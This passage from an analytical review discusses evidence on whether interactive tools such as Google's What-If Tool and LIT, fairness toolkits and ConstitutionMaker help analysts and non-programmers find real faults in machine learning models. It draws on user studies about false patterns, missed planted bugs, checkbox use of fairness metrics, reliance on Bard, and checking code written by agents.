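which is about 40% for ten tests. The census data has 14 features, so an analyst can slice it by 91 different pairs. Even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, one such test per pair would produce four or five false alarms on average. A faster interface makes the problem worse, because it lets her look at more slices in an afternoon.

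Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, doubt that the 60% figure applies to ordinary work. The participants lost nothing by reporting a false pattern, so they had no reason to be cautious, and their charts did not show how uncertain the numbers were. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment by Battle and Heer in which analysts got at most 25% of focused questions wrong.

Sarma and colleagues ran their own experiment with rewards and penalties. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, each showing the profits of 20 of a sales region's 200 stores, and had to pick the regions that were profitable on average. Some saw only a dot for each store, while others saw a confidence interval or a curve showing the likely values of the average. Those who saw only dots did worse than a statistical test that didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Those who saw the uncertainty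 did better than that test, but worse than one that did correct for it. This result matters for the What-If Tool because it draws data points as dots. Its tables show how many people are in each slice, but none of the performance measures that Wexler and colleagues list has a margin of error.

This objection does not apply to every finding. When an analyst edits a record and runs the model again, the new score is exact, and a flat line means that the score did not change across the values tested. Chance can mislead her when she generalizes from a sample, as she does when she compares error rates between slices. A gap of a few points between two small slices could easily be noise, but the faults in the production model and the health model were not, since they affected nearly every record.

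### Faults that people look at and miss

An analyst can also see a real fault and explain it away. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) ran a test similar to the one missing for the smile detector. They planted faults in census data, then gave each of 11 data scientists a model trained on it and one of two tools that show how much each feature contributes to a prediction. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age.

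Kaur and colleagues tested whether participants would notice six issues, some planted and some concerning the model's use. On average, participants noticed 2.5. Four of the 11 noticed the problem at age 38, and only one noticed that three labels for federal workers meant the same thing. The marking was generous, since any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. The questions also pointed participants to the relevant features. Participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

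In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, Kaur and colleagues showed charts with rearranged feature names to about half of them, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it, and few said anything looked suspicious.

Neither tool in the study was the What-If Tool, and the survey participants could not explore the data for themselves. Editing a record in the What-If Tool might have helped someone who wondered about age 38, but the tool might also have misled them. For ages from 17 to 90, the ten default values in its partial dependence plot include roughly 33 and 41 but nothing near 38, so the plot would not show the jump. In a later paper, Kaur and colleagues (2024) name the What-If Tool among the available interactive toolkits and argue from several user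 studies that tools of this general kind do not work as intended. The choice of tool still matters, since people in the 2020 survey who used one of the two tools read its charts more accurately than people who used the other.

The lack of a direct test is common in this field. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools meant to help developers deal with ethical problems in AI. They chose the tools for variety from a list of 145, so the counts describe only their sample. Most of the evaluations assessed whether people could use a tool. Only four publications directly discussed whether a tool was effective, meaning whether using it caused the change its designers wanted. The evaluations included nine workshops, seven worked examples and four illustrative case studies, including the LIT paper.

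### Checking a finding and widening the search

Analysts can check a finding independently of the display that suggested it, which gives Wexler's side a good answer to the charge that exploration turns up false patterns. A programmer can look for a suspected bug in the code, and an analyst who suspects that a model fails for some slice of the data can test it again on data she has not yet looked at. Zgraggen and colleagues found that a statistical correction for every comparison an analyst makes, including those that show nothing interesting, works about as well as a fresh dataset. But the correction requires her to keep count of everything she looked at, which few people do when following their curiosity.

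Checking patterns on fresh data also has a drawback, because it leaves fewer records to explore. If the bank with 50 women over 50 in its test data sets aside half of the records for checking, only about 25 of those women remain in the data it explores. Neither remedy helps with the failures that Kaur and colleagues observed, because people don't check a pattern that seems to make sense.

The number of examples a tool could handle at once also limited what an analyst could find. The What-If Tool could handle about 100,000 in 2019, and in 2020 Tenney and colleagues put LIT's capacity at about 10,000. Both figures are for early versions running on the computers of the time. A sample of 2,000 was enough to reveal the missing feature because the bug affected every record, but a sample that size would include only about two members of a group that makes up 0.1% of the data.

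An analyst can avoid this problem by scanning the full dataset with another program and then inspecting only the slices that look bad. Google's Fairness Indicators, for example, computes error rates for chosen slices of a large dataset, and the user can then open a slice in the What-If Tool. This solves the problem of size, but somebody still has to choose the slices.

Some users of the What-If Tool asked its developers to make the software search automatically for outliers and for subsets on which a model does badly. A program could check all 91 pairs of census features and all 364 combinations of three, whereas the tool's performance table slices by two at most. It could also correct for the number of comparisons it made. But a search for high error rates would have missed the swapped health readings, because the error rates were fine. It would have listed the frog among the model's mistakes,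 but a person would still have had to look at the picture.

Berman and colleagues describe an evaluation that compared an automated tool with an interactive one. The evaluators noted that automation made users more efficient, but might reduce their understanding because they explored less. AutoHistograms is a compromise that automates the choice of categories but leaves the exploring to a person.

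## Can people without coding or machine learning skills take part?

Wexler and colleagues first intended the What-If Tool for journalists and activists. Because it needs a trained model and a dataset, they eventually designed it for computer science students, data scientists, product managers and machine learning practitioners.

### Who tried the What-If Tool

The tool's developers spent 15 months on its design, starting with four teams and eight individuals at Google who were already building models with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. Participants first followed written instructions to connect their own model and data to a prototype. They then explored the model while thinking aloud, and used the prototype in their daily work for two to three weeks before a final interview. After releasing the tool, the developers held a workshop for five machine learning novices, who brought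 data they wanted to model. A second, public workshop at Harvard drew more than 70 people from the local data science and machine learning community. Attendees worked through ready-made demonstrations and could ask the developers for help.

The studies are reasonable evidence that practitioners can use the tool, but not that a journalist or a loan officer could. Watching people use an interface is a good way to find out what confuses them, and weeks of daily use can show whether a tool suits real work. But the participants at Google could already build models, and the Harvard audience came mostly from the field. Only the five novices were at all like the people the team first had in mind, and they had the developers in the room. Wexler and colleagues do not report how many of the five could answer a question about their model unaided, or what either workshop's follow-up survey found.

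Many users were new to partial dependence plots and counterfactuals, so the team added explanations throughout the interface. The interactivity also confused people. In an early version, moving a classification threshold immediately rearranged the data points. Users complained about the constant movement and the delays, although designers usually favor immediate feedback because it shows users the effect of each action. The team replaced the points in that part of the tool with confusion matrices and ROC curves, which plot a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold.

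Users much preferred the steadier view, but it required just as much expertise, since they still had to know how to read a ROC curve. Wexler and colleagues call lowering the necessary expertise a "particularly important future direction" because it could let a much wider range of people take part.

### Code, statistics and access

A loan officer who wants to check her bank's model has to write code, understand the statistics and get access to the model. A visual interface removes most of the coding, but only once the tool is running. In TensorBoard, the dashboard that comes with TensorFlow, a user of the What-If Tool can fill in a dialog box to load the data and connect to a model. This works if somebody has already prepared both in TensorFlow's formats. For other models, somebody has to write a Python function that sends records to the model and returns its predictions.

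LIT also needs setup code. According to PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, the guide in the tool's code repository, users who want to examine their own model must write a data loader, a wrapper for the model and a short script that launches the tool with both. The loan officer needs an engineer to do this once, after which she can work in her browser without programming.

The statistics remain difficult. The loan officer can switch from demographic parity to equal opportunity with a click, but she has to know what each requires, and even Wexler and colleagues printed the wrong definition of equal opportunity. She also has to know that a gap between two small slices may be due to chance.

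Black-box inspection makes access a little easier, because the user needs only the model's predictions. The tool's main visualization also stores and processes data locally, so bank staff could explore records that the bank is not allowed to send to an outside server. Both features mainly help insiders, since a journalist investigating the bank would still need its permission to run the model. The MIT students who studied police stops avoided this problem by training their own model on public records, but they could then learn about the department only through a model that imitated its decisions.

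Many people will use a model when none of these barriers exists. Wexler also worked on Bach Doodle (2019), a web app in which anyone could write a melody and have a model harmonize it. Google Research reports more than 50 million requests for harmonies in three days. But these users weren't inspecting the model. Someone who disliked one harmony had no way to find out whether the model did worse on some kinds of melody than on others.

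### How practitioners use fairness toolkits

Wexler wants non-programmers to help inspect models. The argument for including them is that people with different knowledge will notice different faults. Critics of fairness toolkits (software packages for measuring and reducing bias) doubt that easier tools lead to better judgement. They worry that users will reduce fairness to whatever the software measures, and that the same managers will still decide which models to use.

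In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched eleven practitioners try two toolkits for the first time, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. Both are mainly libraries of code, and the participants had five years of programming experience on average. Before the session, each participant built a model from about 650 records of Portuguese school students to predict who needed extra tutoring. They then spent an hour with the researchers, thinking aloud as they tried to assess and improve the model's fairness.

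Nine of the eleven participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of these nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features, and none considered whether other features might act as proxies. Of the seven participants who had originally planned to predict a number, five switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Most participants copied code directly from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to think through the implications of choosing a fairness measure or sensitive feature.

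All of these people could program, so a lack of coding skill does not explain their mistakes, but a lack of training and time probably does. Deng and colleagues also surveyed 56 practitioners, and 14 of the 24 who answered a question about time pressure said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. A loan officer with the same choices in a visual interface could make the same mistakes. For instance, if the bank had removed sex from the model's inputs, she would have to know to still compare the model's errors for men and women.

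The study also found some support for visual tools. Six participants found Fairlearn's dashboard of charts useful, although its developers had stopped working on it. One, who had a background in human rights, had been uncomfortable not seeing what the toolkit did to the data, and felt more at ease with the charts. Others thought charts would help them explain results to managers. Several wanted to consult experts on education or law, and of the 27 survey respondents who said whom they would consult about a fairness issue, 20 chose experts in the relevant business area. These practitioners wanted non-programmers to advise them and understand their results, which is a more modest kind of participation than Wexler's but may be easier to achieve, because the advisers don't have to learn the software.

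In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners about the same two toolkits. Twenty had already used one of them. The other ten worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, took a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then worked on a second model, which predicted how much medical care people would use. Before the tutorial, thinking about fairness did not come naturally to them. Afterwards, they discussed whether the predictions might be unfair and weighed measures of fairness against accuracy.

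However, six of these ten, and six of the 20 experienced users, used the toolkits uncritically. They applied every available measure without considering what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once an often arbitrary measure reached a certain value. This is the "checkbox culture" of the title. Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits changed, for better or worse, how people thought about questions of harm beyond unfair predictions, such as whether anyone should build the model at all. Their results therefore support the charge that toolkits can narrow how people think about fairness, but not that they distract people from other harms. The improvement among the ten newcomers was also not necessarily due to the software, since one of them gave more credit to the discussion with the interviewer.

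The criticism about power is harder for Wexler's side to answer. Participants often told Balayn and colleagues that they could point out harms, but that the people who had requested the model made the final decision about using it. If the loan officer finds that the model treats self-employed applicants badly, somebody else will decide whether the bank fixes it. Wexler's side can reply that nobody can object to a failure they have not seen, and that a clear chart is more persuasive than a suspicion. This is true, but it means the interface is useful mainly where managers are willing to listen.

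The best support in these studies for wider participation comes from three of Balayn and colleagues' participants, who had trained in ethics, industrial design and sociology as well as machine learning. They identified more of the relevant harms than the other participants did and were more critical of their own work. But three people are too few for a firm conclusion, and because they had trained in machine learning, they are poor evidence of how someone without that training, such as a loan officer, would do.

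More recent work suggests that the organizational problems persist. Boufaied (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, reports on 26 interviews with practitioners across 23 countries. The practitioners recognized that fairness mattered but often gave it low priority, and their practices were inconsistent.

People without technical skills may find it easier to take part when a toolkit covers something other than the model's scores. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) describes a toolkit for complying with the EU's AI Act. Its developers tried it with three executives at a small AI company, 17 people at a telecommunications company, including its legal team, and 54 people on a master's programme in ethical AI. A lawyer can contribute to a discussion of legal duties without reading a confusion matrix. But the sessions assessed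 whether people could use the toolkit in their work, not whether any AI system became fairer.

### From inspecting a model to instructing it

Chatbots gave non-programmers a new way to take part, because people can instruct them in ordinary language. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Wedin et al., 2023), a paper on which Wexler is the third of eight authors, presents a tool for changing how a chatbot behaves. The user describes the chatbot and starts talking to it. At each turn, the tool shows three possible replies, and the user can praise, criticize or rewrite any of them. To praise or criticize a reply, she picks a reason suggested by a language model or writes her own. The language model then turns her feedback into a rule, called a principle, which the tool adds to the chatbot's instructions.

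For example, one participant told a travel chatbot about a week's holiday in Japan, and it immediately produced a seven-day itinerary. She complained that it had ignored the user's interests. Her complaint led to a principle that the chatbot should ask about interests before providing an itinerary. A user can then rewind the conversation to check whether the chatbot follows the new principle.

Petridis and colleagues tested ConstitutionMaker with 14 employees of a large technology company, including designers, engineers and data scientists, who had all written instructions for language models before. Each spent 20 minutes with the tool and 20 minutes with a simpler version, which showed one reply at a time and left users to write the principles themselves. Twelve preferred the full version. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the full version 5.8 and the simpler one 4.0 for helping them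 guide the chatbot effectively. They rated the mental effort at 3.0 with the full version and 5.2 with the simpler one. They also produced more principles with the full version, an average of 6.8 per chatbot compared with 4.4. These figures don't show whether the chatbots became better for anyone else.

It is also unclear how far the principles expressed the participants' own views. For 45 of the 95 principles they produced with the full tool, participants chose a reason that the language model had written. One participant disliked an answer but could not say why until he read the model's suggestions. These may have expressed a view he already held or led him to a new one.

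Someone using ConstitutionMaker doesn't need to code and needs hardly any statistics, because she judges one reply at a time. But she doesn't get the overview that slices of the data provide. A parent might refine a travel chatbot for families without discovering that it gives poor advice to wheelchair users.

The other risk is that people will believe what a chatbot tells them. In *Take It, Leave It, or Fix It*, Qian and Wexler (2024) gave 76 software engineers a ten-question multiple-choice exam on their company's rules for writing Java, a programming language. For five questions, participants could first use Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, then revise their answer using documentation and search engines. For the other five, the order was reversed. Adding Bard improved less experienced engineers' scores on open-ended questions about a piece of code, but had no effect on experts' scores.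 Participants felt more productive with Bard but spent more time when using it. They relied on it more as the exam went on, but reported trusting it less.

Qian and Wexler see this as evidence of automation complacency, in which people check an automated system too little and do worse as a result. But when the researchers gave Bard the full questions and answer options, it averaged 7.5 out of 10, while the participants averaged only 4.9. Most of them would probably have done better by copying everything into Bard and accepting its answers. The exam software happened to make copying the options difficult, so people often asked Bard whether one particular answer was right, and it could produce an argument for any of them. Those who asked it to compare two answers had more success. The participants' difficulty therefore came partly from how they questioned Bard, not only from how much they trusted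 its replies.

Anyone who asks a chatbot about a model could make the same mistake. Asking "Is this model fair to women?" invites a reassuring answer, while asking for the model's error rates for men and women produces numbers the user can check. Still, the study is only indirect evidence about non-programmers. Its "novices" were professional engineers with less relevant experience, and Bard was much weaker than current chatbots.

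### Coding agents and the checking that remains

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on request, have since removed much of the coding barrier. The loan officer can ask one in plain English to calculate the model's accuracy for women over 50, or to write the setup script for LIT. But she can't easily check the program. Suppose the bank's test data include 50 women over 50, and the model is right about 25 of them. If the agent's program drops 20 records with a missing value, and the model was wrong about all 20, the calculated accuracy is 25 out of 30, or 83%, instead of 50%. An engineer might spot the line of code that drops the records, but the loan officer would see only the 83%.

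Even professional engineers described verifying and steering AI-written code as a continuing part of their job in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), a study that followed them over time. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a study in which novice developers often accepted suggestions with little checking. Neither work covers non-programmers who inspect models, but people who cannot read code are unlikely to check it better than novice developers do.

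A visual interface could help here. If the loan officer can see the records behind the 83%, she may notice 30 women where she expected 50. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) similarly argues that letting people review each step of a spreadsheet agent's work as it happens, as the agent PISTA does, gives them a better basis for trust than a finished result does. Wexler wanted visual inspection to spare people from writing code, but it may now be more useful for checking code that an agent has written.

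### Whether the tools are still maintained

The What-If Tool is still available, but its development has largely stopped. RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool* dates the latest release to October 2021. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PAIR-code / what-if-tool issue stats* shows that the developers merged no proposed code changes in the year to July 2025, although Ecosyste.ms also records a code upload in September 2024. As of August 2026, PAIR had not archived the What-If Tool, though it had archived Facets and LLM Comparator, making their code read-only.

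The newest discussion in the tool's Google Groups forum dates from October 2023, when Wexler answered a question about how to interpret fairness. Earlier that year, he helped someone who got an error when starting the tool with a model from another software library. One user was stuck on the statistics and the other on the setup, neither of which the interface had made easy.

LIT is better maintained. PAIR has renamed it the Learning Interpretability Tool, and it now handles images and tables as well as text. Version 1.3, released in October 2024 (SourceForge, 2024), updated how people run the tool on Google's cloud service, and they can use it to debug the instructions they give to large language models such as Gemini and Llama. As of April 2026, the newest version on PAIR's *Releases* page was a minor update, 1.3.1, though the guide in the repository still described LIT as under active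 development by a small team.

Slow maintenance is a bigger problem for people who cannot program. An engineer can often repair a tool that no longer works with newer software. The loan officer would have to ask a colleague or a coding agent to do it, and would again depend on code she cannot check.
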